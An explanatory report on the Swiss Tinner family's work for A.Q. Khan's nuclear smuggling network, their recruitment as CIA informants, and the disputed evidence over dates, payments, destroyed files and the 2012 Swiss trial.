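# The Tinner family as CIA informants inside the A.Q. Khan nuclear network

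## The Khan network and the Tinners' work for it

Friedrich Tinner was a Swiss mechanical engineer who specialised in vacuum valves. From the late 1990s until 2003 he and his sons, Urs and Marco, made and bought equipment for a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The network sold nuclear weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. All three Tinners also became paid CIA informants. Accounts differ on when that began, but the latest date given is June 2003. Britain's MI6 worked on the same case.

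The fullest account of what the family did for Khan comes from the Swiss federal criminal court, the Bundesstrafgericht (2012), which convicted all three Tinners. It needs some care because they had struck a plea bargain, so the judges checked the agreed facts against the file instead of holding a full trial, and the Swiss government had already destroyed a large part of that file. Much of the rest comes from B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's organiser in Dubai. He talked to the Malaysian police, who had an interest in clearing a Malaysian factory, and later to German and Swiss investigators.

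### What a centrifuge does, and why its parts look ordinary

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a cylinder at high speed. The heavier molecules move out to the wall and the lighter ones collect near the centre, which leaves one stream of gas slightly richer in uranium-235 than the other.

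Each centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and handles very little gas. No existing centrifuge alone can bring natural uranium even to the 3 to 5 percent enrichment that a power reactor needs, as Barzashka and Oelrich explain in *Enrichment Cascades*. Engineers therefore pipe many of them together in a cascade, which sends the enriched stream forward to the next machine and the depleted stream back to the previous one. A working plant holds thousands of centrifuges.

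Weapons need a far higher share of uranium-235, around 90 percent, but the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to that level. The Swiss judges noted that one plant can produce a large amount of low-enriched uranium for power stations or a small amount of highly enriched uranium for bombs, and that the operator switches between them by changing the gas connections. The court therefore had to examine at length what the Tinners' goods were for.

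Khan's network sold two centrifuge models, which the Pakistanis called the P1 and the P2. The P1 has an aluminium rotor (the part that spins). The P2 has a rotor of maraging steel, an especially strong alloy, so it spins faster and enriches more. Libya called its versions the L-1 and L-2.

Besides the rotor, building centrifuges requires less exotic equipment, including valves, pumps, leak detectors, casings, pipework, and the lathes that cut the parts. Most of these items also have civilian buyers, so they are called dual-use goods. The main exporting countries coordinate their controls on them through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) apply to software and know-how as well as hardware. A set of drawings can therefore need a licence, as a machine tool can.

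The controls had wide gaps. The Malaysian Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that experts at the country's atomic licensing board, shown photographs of seized parts, could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge and thought they could go into many industrial or household products. The police concluded that only someone who already knew the network existed could recognise such parts for what they were. The factory that machined the parts had bought 300 tonnes of aluminium that was on no control list. Marco Tinner, writing from custody, similarly argued in his defence that his early deliveries fell outside the Swiss control list because they were not made of the materials it specified.

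### How Khan's suppliers worked

In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. According to Bunn's *Corruption and Nuclear Proliferation* (2009), he returned to Pakistan with stolen centrifuge designs and photographs, and he knew which European firms supplied the parts and whom to ask there. Pakistan lacked the industry to build the machines alone, so Khan started out as a buyer, paying European engineers and firms for what it was missing. Bunn counts Friedrich Tinner among the most important of these suppliers.

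Khan later began selling through the same contacts. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein write that his first major sale was to Iran in 1987. In 1990 he made an offer to Iraq, whose officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample. As they read the evidence, North Korea received at least designs and a few sample centrifuges. Both worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that also helped the Swiss prosecutors with the Tinner case, so their account is informed but not detached.

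By the late 1990s the business was centred in Dubai. Tahir, a Sri Lankan, ran a family trading firm there and had met Khan while selling air-conditioning equipment to his laboratory. He told the Malaysian police that his first job for Khan came in 1994 or 1995, when he shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. The Iranians paid about 3 million dollars in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and was kept in the flat Khan used on his visits. After that Tahir became what Albright and Hinderstein call the chief organiser and "money man", placing orders with the suppliers and paying them.

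Albright and Hinderstein count roughly half a dozen key workshops spread across Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Each typically imported metal, equipment or sub-components, made its part, and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, the document that identifies the final user of the goods. The network then repacked everything in Dubai for Libya.

Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets. In South Africa, a company called Tradefin built the equipment that feeds gas into a cascade and withdraws it, and tried without success to make P2 rotors. The South African branch stayed hidden longest. Police did not raid the factory until September 2004, almost a year after the network began to collapse, and found a two-storey steel processing system packed in 11 freight containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

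In Malaysia the work went to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam. According to the police, its managers and workers believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE made 14 types of component for a single order worth about 13 million ringgit and sent them to a Dubai trading company in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. A delivery note from August 2002 names one Dubai company as the recipient, but the goods went to another, the Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, on Urs Tinner's instructions. SCOPE later became important to the story, but Albright and Hinderstein credit it with only 15 percent of the components meant for Libya.

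Albright and Rietz write in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the network involved "upwards of 50 key people". Bunn counts participants in some twenty countries, though many of the firms among them may not have known what they were part of. Tahir described a loose group with no head or deputy head, a description that suited him because others identified him as its manager. The Swiss court found that the Tinners, at least, worked almost exclusively under his direction.

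### The Libyan order

Libya was the most ambitious customer. After it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, spent years reconstructing what it had bought. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces the first contact to January 1984, when Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who judged it beyond the country's means. A second round of talks from 1989 to 1991 gave Libya some L-1 documents and components but no complete machines. Libya came back in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and the parts for 200 more.

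Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2 centrifuges, an order later raised to 10,000, with all the supporting equipment. The IAEA places the order after September 2000, when two sample L-2s reached Libya. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) dates it to the late 1990s. The Swiss court had the minutes of a meeting in late October 1998 at which Khan, Tahir, Friedrich and Urs Tinner discussed buying machine tools able to make every part for 2,000 "machines" a year. Friedrich conceded that this probably meant centrifuges. The two dates may be closer than they look, because planning on an industrial scale was under way two years before the IAEA's date, whether or not Libya had formally ordered anything.

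A P2 centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, so 10,000 centrifuges required about a million parts. Libya also ordered a machine shop, Workshop 1001, to make spares and more centrifuges. Most of the shop's equipment came from or through Spain and Italy.

Estimates of the plant's potential output differ. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 10,000 machines would have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Horst Pütter, a Urenco specialist who advised the German prosecutors, studied plans seized in South Africa for a plant of 5,832 centrifuges and estimated that it could make enough for nearly three warheads a month. The smaller plant should not yield three times as much, so either the two estimates rest on quite different assumptions or one of them is wrong. The Swiss judges quoted Pütter's figure but noted that he had not been formally sworn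 in as an expert.

Libya never came close to either number. In late 2000 it began installing small L-1 cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but it had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. L-2 components arrived in bulk from December 2002, but none were rotating parts.

### Father and sons

Friedrich's tie to Khan was the oldest. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, date it to the 1970s, while the Malaysian police put it in the 1980s. Either way, he was in the trade long before Libya. In 1990 he sent goods to Iraq's centrifuge programme, but the Jordanian authorities impounded them under the UN embargo. The Swiss judges regarded him as the leading figure in the family. He taught the network's technicians what he knew about vacuum and valve technology and about feeding gas into a cascade. He also shared his contacts at sensitive suppliers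 with his sons.

He told investigators that he grew suspicious only in 2002, or perhaps earlier, when Urs showed him drawings of P1 parts. That is hard to reconcile with a diagram on Marco's computer, which Friedrich had digitised in December 2000. It showed 5,832 linked machines enriching uranium to 90 percent. The plans that South African police later seized were for a plant with the same number of machines.

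Marco ran the family companies, Phitec and Traco, and handled the paperwork for the business with Khan and Tahir. He also designed storage vessels and had them delivered to Tahir. At the trial he confirmed that Tahir had made him use code names from 1997 on. The court described his role as indispensable but limited to carrying out the work. It also convicted him of a separate forgery for inventing two orders in January 2003 to explain incoming money to his bank.

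According to an official accounting report, the Tinners and their companies received 22.5 million Swiss francs between 1996 and October 2002, all of it from Tahir's orders. About 9.3 million francs of this went to suppliers. The court never learned how the three Tinners divided the rest or how much of it was profit.

Urs worked on site. He went to Dubai to set up Desert Electrical, trained mechanics there, and digitised centrifuge drawings for Khan. In April 2002 he became a full-time consultant at SCOPE on Tahir's recommendation. He installed machine tools there that his father had helped to buy, along with others that came through Traco. SCOPE staff told police that he always took back his drawings once a component was finished and wiped the technical files from the computer, saying this was to protect trade secrets. The judges accepted one mitigating factor, that he had come so close to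 a highly secret operation that he could no longer leave it without risking serious personal harm.

How much the three knew about the customer remained contested. Tahir claimed that every contractor understood the goods were for Libya, but none of the Tinners confessed to that. Friedrich and Urs said they had assumed the centrifuges were for Pakistan, although Urs admitted to German investigators that Tahir told him about Libya shortly before the network was exposed. The court did not need to settle the point, because it reasoned that anyone who helped Khan enrich uranium after his nuclear tests in May 1998 accepted that a weapons programme might result.

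### The 13 counts

Prosecutors charged the Tinners with promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons, an offence under the Swiss War Materiel Act. The charge covered the period from 1998 for Friedrich and from 1999 for his sons, up to 18 June 2003, the date of their contract with a CIA front company. It had 13 counts, and the Tinners admitted them all.

Five counts concern goods and services for Dubai. The family bought machine tools for a training workshop and taught mechanics and technicians there. They supplied storage vessels for uranium gas. They built two test modules, small practice cascades of 9 and 19 centrifuges, and commissioned an electronic control for a cascade of 64, together with some of its parts. Libya began to install cascades of these three sizes in late 2000.

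Two counts are about information. The Tinners wrote and translated operating manuals for training, and they redrew the technical drawings of P1 and P2 parts from older blueprints.

Two more counts cover Turkey, where the Tinners supplied workshop equipment and trained staff. Another two cover Malaysia, where they equipped SCOPE, produced P2 components there, and bought raw material, including aluminium tubes for P1 rotors.

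The last two counts cover P2 components that the Tinners had other firms make for delivery to various countries, and 1,382 valves for the enrichment plant. The Tinners delivered only some of the valves, and Friedrich told the court that 100 to 200 had been sent.

The judges found that the Tinners had played an important part in training the people who were to build centrifuge plants in Libya. They found that the family had played a smaller part in making components, in quantities well short of what weapons-grade enrichment requires. Pütter likewise testified that the family's efforts did not go beyond small installations for testing and practice. However, a planning document, apparently from data carriers seized at Marco's home, described a plant of 7,100 centrifuges, which Pütter considered typical of a design for high enrichment. The judges did not consider it a technically demanding contribution.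 They still thought the agreed sentences were too light, but accepted them because a full trial might have ended without a conviction.

### Dates, 1998 to 2014

- **28 May 1998:** Pakistan tests nuclear weapons.
- **Late October 1998:** Friedrich and Urs Tinner meet Khan and Tahir to plan training and machine purchases.
- **September 2000:** Libya receives two sample P2 centrifuges. By the IAEA's chronology, the order for thousands more follows.
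- **April 2002:** Urs becomes a full-time consultant at SCOPE.
- **December 2002:** P2 components begin to reach Libya in large quantities.
- **18 June 2003:** The Tinners sign a contract with a CIA front company.
- **Early October 2003:** Italian authorities seize centrifuge parts bound for Libya from the ship BBC China. Urs leaves SCOPE the same month.
- **19 December 2003:** Libya renounces its nuclear weapons programme.
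- **February 2004:** Khan confesses to selling nuclear technology and receives a conditional pardon.
- **8 October 2004:** German police arrest Urs. Five days later Swiss prosecutors open a case against him and Marco.
- **5 September 2005:** Swiss authorities take Friedrich and Marco into custody. Friedrich is out by February 2006, but his sons stay inside until the winter of 2008–09.
- **14 November 2007:** The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, orders the destruction of the seized Tinner files.
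- **25 September 2012:** The federal criminal court convicts all three.
- **12 November 2014:** The same court acquits the man who had designed the control for the 64-machine cascade on Marco's behalf. The prosecutors had charged him only with work done after 18 June 2003. By then, the Bundesstrafgericht (2014) held, the Tinners were cooperating with the Americans and no longer committing the offence, so there was no crime left for him to have assisted.

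## Three views of what the recruitment achieved

People who studied the case or took part in it disagree about what the CIA gained from recruiting the Tinners. Some call the recruitment a decisive intelligence success. Others accept that the family helped, but say that it came over late, for money and out of fear, and has since exaggerated its part. A third group focuses mainly on the harm: smuggling that continued while the CIA watched, lost evidence, and Swiss courts that could not do their work. Nearly everyone in the argument has a stake in it. The Tinners wanted to stay out of prison, the CIA wanted credit, and the Swiss parliamentarians were defending their own powers against their government.

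### A decisive intelligence success

The public case for success begins with George Tenet's *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a speech the CIA director gave at Georgetown University on 5 February, four months after the seizure of the BBC China. Most of it defended the agency's estimate of Iraq's weapons, which searchers had failed to find. Tenet conceded that the CIA had lacked enough human intelligence of its own on Iraq, but near the end he cited Libya and Khan as proof that its spies had done better elsewhere.

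He said American and British intelligence knew when Libya had started its first nuclear programme, shelved it and resumed work. They knew about the restart, he said, because "we had penetrated Libya's foreign supplier network". In the autumn of 2003, by his account, they worked with foreign partners to find and stop a shipment of centrifuge parts.

The same knowledge strengthened the position of the CIA and the British when the Libyans approached them about disarming. The Libyans offered to show their Scud-B missiles, and the visitors asked to see the longer-range Scud-Cs. According to Tenet, the Libyans revealed their weapon design only after the CIA and the British had convinced them that they knew the nuclear programme was for weapons.

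Tenet claimed even more about the Khan network. He said the CIA, working with the British, had pieced together its scientists, front companies, finances and factories on three continents, and that spies had got inside it through "a series of daring operations over several years". According to the non-proliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis in Arms Control Wonk's *Swiss Shred Tinner Docs; Khan Talks* (2008), Tenet used the same phrase in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm*, and said the access began in the late 1990s.

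The speech did not name the Tinners, but journalists made the connection. In *The One Percent Doctrine*, the reporter Ron Suskind identified the daring operation as the recruitment of Urs Tinner. Lewis retells Suskind's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006). Tenet and Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA operations officer, briefed President Bush and Vice President Cheney on the coming BBC China shipment, and the group settled on a "double play". The CIA would have the ship stopped, and Urs would slip out of Malaysia with his personnel file and a hard disk of technical drawings. Lewis thought this broadly confirmed what *Der Spiegel* and *Focus* had reported in Germany in early 2005, though he complained that Suskind gave almost no sources.

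William Broad and David Sanger reported the fullest claims for the whole family's contribution in The New York Times in August 2008, drawing on unnamed officials. AFP's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs* (2008) summarises their report that the Tinners were paid 10 million dollars for a flow of secret information that helped end Libya's weapons programme, expose Iran's nuclear work and undo Khan's network. CIA spokesman Mark Mansfield would not discuss the Tinners with AFP, but he called the network's disruption "a genuine and very significant intelligence success".

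The CIA's named spokesmen praised the operation without mentioning the family, and most officials who credited the family did so anonymously. Gary Samore, who ran the non-proliferation office of the US National Security Council when the operation began, spoke on the record. He considered the Tinners' information about Iran's buying more valuable than their information about Libya's.

Most arguments about the recruitment depend on whether Libya would have disarmed anyway. Samore's is harder to refute because, if the Tinners gave Washington early information about what Iran was buying, that would have been worth having whatever Libya did. But his argument assumes that a family working mainly on the Libyan order could see the Iranian side of the business.

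The success view also has a good general argument behind it, which the officials barely made. Because the parts looked ordinary and the paperwork was false, an outsider could watch the trade for years and learn little. The people placing the orders knew how the parts fitted together, and they were by definition smugglers. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept that the Tinners were criminals and that the CIA paid them well without seeing either as an objection.

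Lewis took the idea furthest. In May 2008, noting that nobody seemed to be going to prison, he wrote in a blog post that he was "pretty convinced" the CIA had had the entire network on its payroll by 2003. This was a hunch, and it is weakened by the prison or house-arrest sentences that Albright and Rietz list for three other members, one in a German case and two in South Africa.

### Help that came late, for money and out of fear

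David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security has followed the Tinners longer than almost anyone. Its *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* says they played an important part in helping the CIA and MI6 break the network, but that their role has "often been exaggerated, often with their encouragement". The paper's explanation is that the Tinners and some sympathisers hoped a better story would prevent a prosecution.

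Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting* reported that Urs Tinner claimed on Swiss television to have tipped off the CIA about the Libyan shipment. In late 2010, according to Swissinfo's *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case*, all three Tinners still maintained their innocence and said that their spying had exposed Libya's programme and toppled Khan's ring. They pleaded guilty less than two years later.

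Albright told Swissinfo that the Tinners "knew what they were doing and they only stopped because they got caught", and that the CIA probably forced them to turn on Khan. He also said there was "no doubt" that they had provided a valuable service. The institute compares them to mafia informers, whose testimony can break up a gang without making them innocent. Albright and Rietz, writing after the trial, called the recruitment far more successful than Washington's later efforts to get the family out of trouble. Albright therefore thinks highly of the operation but poorly of the recruits, and people who quote only one of these judgments tend to misrepresent his view.

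The Swiss judges gave the Tinners less credit. At the trial in 2012, they repeatedly asked what the cooperation had amounted to. According to Albright and Rietz, the presiding judge, Walter Wüthrich, said that the Tinners had refused to explain or prove that it made a significant contribution to breaking up the network. Friedrich said that he alone had made the first contact with the CIA and had then expected his sons to join in. His answers suggested that the work began only in 2003, and Urs did not contradict him.

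The judges also considered whether the Tinners had worked for the CIA to help destroy the network or to make money and escape punishment. They settled mainly on the second explanation. Tahir had fallen behind with his payments, and the Tinners were afraid of what would happen if they turned the Americans down. The judges seem to have been swayed most by the family's failure to explain convincingly why, if their offences went back to 1998 and 1999, they had not gone to the Swiss or American authorities years earlier. They declined to treat the work for the CIA as an important reason for leniency, although the prosecutors had counted it in the family's favour when they negotiated the sentences.

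In setting the sentence, the judges found that the Tinners had not shown what they achieved, which is different from finding that they had achieved nothing. The family had reasons to keep quiet even if they had more to tell. Spying for a foreign state was an offence in Switzerland, although the government had blocked a prosecution for it. Much of the documentary record was gone, and the United States had given the court no legal assistance.

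A frightened man who needs money can still hand over excellent information. His motives matter more in judging whether he handed over all of it, because someone trying to save himself has reason to leave out whatever would make his position worse.

### Too high a price

Among critics who stress the harm done, the official Swiss objection concerns the courts. When the Federal Council ordered the destruction of the Tinner files, it relied on emergency powers that the constitution reserves for urgent, necessary and proportionate measures. *Fall Tinner* (2009), the report of the parliamentary oversight delegation (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), found that no concrete danger had existed at the time. It called the decision disproportionate and a serious intrusion on judicial independence, and concluded that the government had preferred to meet American demands.

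The dispute had widened by July 2009, when the delegation wrote to the presidents of both chambers of parliament about an institutional conflict between the government and the judiciary, which had begun to affect parliament's own right to information. The Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of parliament's supervisory committees, describes the dispute in detail. *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik* (Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter, 2025) records that the federal investigating magistrate, when recommending charges in December 2010, thought it troubling for the rule of law that one branch of the state should disregard and obstruct another.

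Dick Marty, who chaired the Swiss Senate's foreign affairs committee, had said much the same in 2008. In Swissinfo's *Cabinet comes under fire over nuclear documents*, he said the cabinet had probably bowed to pressure from the United States. He had already investigated the CIA's secret prisoner flights for the Council of Europe, so he was not inclined to give the agency the benefit of the doubt. The government has always maintained that it acted lawfully. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, whose member was the justice minister behind the decision, defended the decision on grounds of security and sovereignty.

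Another complaint, which some European officials share, is that the Americans let the smuggling continue. The best support for it comes from Tenet himself. If his spies were inside the network for several years, the network kept trading all that time while the CIA watched. Libya's P2 deliveries all fall within those years. Tenet also told his Georgetown audience that Khan was "shaving years off" the time that Libya and others needed to build a bomb.

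Designs are a worse problem than hardware because copied files cannot be recovered by intercepting a ship. Albright's *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (2008) reported that investigators had found plans in the Tinners' computer files for warheads smaller and more sophisticated than the one in the plans Libya had been given. Albright asked why smugglers would hold such plans unless they had sold them or meant to. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, written for the Arms Control Association, raised the possibility that copies had reached other members of the network, or customers such as Iran and North Korea.

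Defenders of the operation can answer that an intelligence service that acts at the first opportunity catches only the people it already knows about. The late discovery of the South African workshop gives this some support, but it also suggests that years of access, if the CIA really had them, did not quickly end the whole network.

Albright is partly a critic too, because he objects to what Washington did after the arrests. His institute judged that a "muddled" American intervention revealed far more about the secret operation than a quiet guilty plea would have, and got in the way of a legal precedent that might have deterred future suppliers. It thought the CIA should either have moved the Tinners out of Switzerland once the job was done or encouraged them to plead guilty early. Albright and Rietz add that an operation of this kind on a friendly state's soil should need the agreement of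 senior law-enforcement and diplomatic officials as well as intelligence officials.

Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan had earlier written, in a 2010 report quoted by Swissinfo, that the CIA probably saw little choice but to act alone. They described Swiss domestic intelligence as "ill-prepared to help" and said that before 2004 Switzerland had shown little willingness to stop the Tinners or Khan's other agents there.

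### Where the views collide

Much of this can be true at once. The CIA may have run a successful operation with recruits who deserve little credit for it, and the American and Swiss governments may have handled the aftermath badly. Albright more or less holds this view. The oversight delegation was judging the conduct of the Swiss government, so its criticism does not depend on whether the recruitment helped to bring down Khan. Tenet was speaking eight months before the first Tinner was arrested, when there was no Swiss trial to obstruct.

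The plainest contradiction is over when the CIA gained access to the network. Tenet dated it to the late 1990s, while Friedrich's answers in court pointed to 2003. Both can be right if the agency first gained access through someone else or through intercepted communications. Tenet credited technical intelligence and patient analysis as well as spies.

The main disagreement is over whether the Tinners' help was decisive. If Khan's network would have fallen, and Libya disarmed, at about the same time without them, the strong form of the success view is wrong about Libya, even if the family was useful in other ways.

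If the Tinners were recruited early, they had more time to make a difference, which supports the view that the recruitment succeeded, but the CIA also has to answer for more shipments. If they signed up only in June 2003, less than four months before the BBC China was stopped, there was little smuggling left to watch and little time to affect it.

Five questions of fact divide the three camps:

1. Date: when did each of the three Tinners begin reporting to the CIA, and did they go willingly?
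2. Access: what could they see from their places in the network, and did it include the sales to Iran that Samore cared about?
3. Causal effect: did their information lead to the seizure of the BBC China, and did that seizure make Libya give up its programme?
4. Candour: did they tell the CIA everything they knew and hand over everything they had, including the warhead designs?
5. Cost: what did the network deliver or copy while the CIA was watching, and how much of the later damage in Switzerland came from the recruitment itself, as opposed to the way the two governments tried to hide it?

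## When and how the Tinners were recruited

The Tinners signed a contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003. That date is fairly firm, and the Swiss judges treated it as the end of the Tinners' crimes. People still disagree about whether Urs had already been a CIA informant for years. If he had been, the agency had a paid source in Khan's Dubai workshop, and then in the Malaysian factory, while both were working for Libya.

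### The early date: Urs in Dubai

The early date comes mainly from unnamed American officials, who told Broad and Sanger of The New York Times in 2008 that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and that he later brought in his father and brother. The journalist Douglas Frantz, who has written two books on Khan with his wife Catherine Collins, said that Urs was recruited "as early as 2000". According to Expatica, he learned this from interviews with sources in the US intelligence community. The couple's second book, *Fallout* (2011), begins the story a little earlier, soon after Urs reached Dubai in 1999.

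*Fallout* gives the most detailed version. As Mian retells it in *The Low Politics of Nonproliferation*, Urs was in debt in 1999, had been divorced once, and was in a troubled second marriage. He was working three jobs, including cook and bartender, when Friedrich offered him work for Khan. In a 2011 Fresh Air radio interview, *The 'Fallout' Of The CIA's Race To Get Khan*, Frantz said the CIA was watching Khan's operation closely enough to know when Urs arrived. He said a case officer nicknamed Mad Dog started chatting to Urs in a bar and used his tax problems in Switzerland and trouble over custody of his daughters to press him for information.

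Small payments followed, $500 one time and $1,000 another. Mad Dog also promised to protect Urs if he got into trouble, and later extended the promise to his father, Friedrich, and his brother, Marco. In this version, both joined the payroll in December 2002.

Frantz conceded that parts of the story were "a little murky". Mad Dog never spoke to him or Collins, but Urs and people who knew the officer did. The account of Urs's recruitment therefore rests partly on his own word. He had a great deal to gain from an early recruitment date, because he could pass off every month of reporting to the CIA as undercover work instead of smuggling. In December 2010, weeks before the interview, a Swiss magistrate had recommended charging him.

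An earlier recruitment date would also strengthen the argument in *Fallout* that the CIA was addicted to gathering information and let Khan go on trading for far too long. If the CIA recruited the Tinners in 1999, it waited four years to act, but if it recruited them in 2003, it hardly waited at all, at least as far as the Tinners are concerned.

Some details check out. Urs told the Swiss court that he had been looking for another job abroad in 1998, and the judges accepted that his divorce had made him want to leave Swiss life behind altogether. This fits the description of a man whom a case officer might approach, but it doesn't show that one did. Gary Samore held his post at the National Security Council under President Clinton, so if the operation began during his tenure, it began by January 2001. But "the operation" could mean the wider effort against Khan, which did not depend on any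 one informant.

### The contract of June 2003

The documented events of the recruitment date from 2003. The first was a meeting in Innsbruck, Austria, early that year. It is consistent with either recruitment date, since it could have been the family's first serious conversation with the CIA or a follow-up a few months after they agreed to help.

The contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company, followed in June at Jenins, the village in eastern Switzerland where Marco lived. On paper, the American firm would pay Marco's company, Traco, one million dollars for vacuum technology. According to Albright and Rietz, Friedrich said at the trial that the CIA also paid a daily rate, fees, and money for special jobs. These included buying goods that the family had made for Khan's network and could no longer sell.

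The commercial form probably suited both sides, because it gave the CIA a document that did not mention spying and let Marco, who had forged two orders for his bank that January, explain a large sum respectably.

The New York Times dated the contract to 21 June, but 18 June has better support. Albright and Rietz, who sat through the trial, say the document bears that date. The Bundesstrafgericht's *TPF 2014 123* (2014), the judgment acquitting the man who had designed a cascade control for Marco, separately supports it. According to the prosecutors, Marco told this man on 18 June about "the events of the day" and the cooperation with the American services, so something he thought worth passing on had evidently happened that day. Their account also means that at least one person outside the family knew about the secret CIA arrangement within hours.

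The later date may come from a different event in Jenins, the CIA break-in that opens Collins and Frantz's *Fallout*. The team entered a house in the village just after midnight on 21 June 2003, while the owner was a few miles away in Liechtenstein. The book does not name him in that scene, but he is most likely Marco, whose home the court record places in Jenins. Six people took part, led by Mad Dog. Two were lock specialists, one was a nuclear weapons expert from the Oak Ridge laboratory, and two came from the CIA's station in Vienna. They had orders to copy every document and computer file in the house, and had already copied the files at the owner's office. Nobody had told the Swiss authorities or the CIA's station chief in Bern.

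If both accounts are right, the CIA signed up the Tinners and burgled one of them in the same week. The agency either did not trust its new informants to hand over everything, or wanted its own copies before they could delete anything. Neither motive helps much in dating its first contact with the family, because it might have doubted Marco, who kept the family's records, even if it had been paying Urs for four years.

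### What the 18 June date means in law

The Swiss prosecutors chose 18 June as the end date for the charges. The judges did not find that the Tinners first spoke to the CIA on that date. The Bundesstrafgericht explained in 2012 that the prosecutors had assumed, in the defendants' favour, that the family was working against proliferation from then on. Nobody could test this assumption because the government had removed all the files documenting the cooperation. Swiss law exempts acts aimed at destroying nuclear weapons from its ban on handling them, and the judges thought the Tinners' later conduct might not always have met that condition.

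In the 2014 case, the judge treated this cautious assumption as fact because he needed an end date for the Tinners' crime. He did not need to ask whether Urs had been meeting a case officer in Dubai bars in 1999, and nothing in the reasoning suggests that he asked.

The date is good evidence of when the whole family entered a formal arrangement, but only weak evidence against earlier, looser contact with one son.

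### What the CIA paid

Officials told Broad and Sanger that the CIA paid the Tinners as much as $10 million over four years, but the sums that have been traced are much smaller.

| Payment | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to Urs in Dubai, from about 1999 | 500 or 1,000 dollars at a time | *Fallout*, retold by Mian |
| Initial payment, June 2003 | 1 million dollars | Contract; statements by Marco and Friedrich |
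| A later payment | 250,000 dollars | Marco, before the trial |
| Credits from the front company, December 2003 to January 2004 | 800,000 francs | Swiss accounting report and Marco |
| Two P2 centrifuges | 500,000 dollars | *Fallout*, retold by Mian |
| Valves made for Khan's network | Unknown; stock worth up to 3 million francs | Albright and Rietz, from an invoice price |
| Expenses and daily rates | Unknown | Friedrich and Marco, at the trial |

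Marco and Friedrich said that American agents delivered the first million dollars in cash, which was unusual for a purchase of vacuum technology. Accountants who examined the family's finances for the prosecution found two cash deposits, totaling 1.5 million francs, whose source they could not identify for certain. The Bundesstrafgericht thought the timing suggested that the money came from the CIA. The first million was worth about 1.3 million francs at the mid-2003 exchange rate, so it would account for most of the deposits but not all.

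The valves are the biggest gap. Based on an invoice from a Tinner company, one valve with its electronic control could cost up to 2,000 francs, and the network had ordered about 1,500, which gives the total of 3 million francs. This is a maximum because it assumes that the family had made every valve and that the CIA bought them all at full price. Marco complained in court that the agency had not paid for them in full.

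The figures in the table, with the valves counted at full value, add up to a little under 5 million dollars. Some of that may be double counted, since Marco's 250,000 dollars could be part of the 800,000 francs. The judges' evidence implies a lower total of about 3.1 million francs, or roughly 2.4 million dollars. They put the Tinners' total receipts at 25.6 million francs, of which all but that amount, 22.5 million, came from Tahir.

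The 10 million figure might still be right, since some of the money may never have reached an account that Swiss investigators could see. They traced about 1.2 million francs of American origin to a law firm and nearly 0.7 million more to other accounts, including those of a company Marco owned. The United States gave the court no help. Marco said that proper books had existed but were among the files the government destroyed. When he could not say how much he had made, Judge Peter Popp told him, "I do not ask for the last penny". The judges did not believe the family was as poor as it claimed.

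The officials' figure could also include expenses beyond payments to the family, such as travel, equipment, or buying up parts. Or the officials may have exaggerated, or repeated a number that had grown as it was passed along. *Fallout*, which is critical of the CIA, gives a much lower figure. Mian reports that the Tinners' pay came to a few hundred thousand dollars at most, and that sales such as the two centrifuges may have brought the total to several million. The pay estimate is hard to reconcile with the contract, which alone provided for a million.

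The known payments do not help the officials' case in the dating dispute. The officials spread their total over four years, but the large sums that can be traced all date from June 2003 or later. For the years before that, the only figures are the small cash payments in *Fallout*. If Urs was an informant from 1999 or 2000, the CIA seems to have paid him little, and to have paid the family large sums only once all of them had signed on.

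### Which date the evidence supports

Evidence in court suggested that the Tinners were recruited in 2003, since Friedrich said the first contact was his and Urs did not correct him. Albright and Rietz note that this conflicts with press reports of a recruitment in 2000 or 2001, and they write that the family turned against the network in 2003.

Friedrich had good reasons to prefer a late date, however. The family was asking the judges to approve a plea bargain in which all three admitted that they had knowingly supported a weapons programme until 18 June 2003. If Urs had testified that he had been working for the CIA since 1999, nearly all the conduct he was admitting would have looked like the work of an informant, and the judges, who already disliked the deal, might have sent the case to a full trial. The bargain required no further time in prison from anyone, so the family had little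 to gain by reopening the question. A late date also spared the CIA awkward questions about what it had watched and for how long, which the family may still have cared about.

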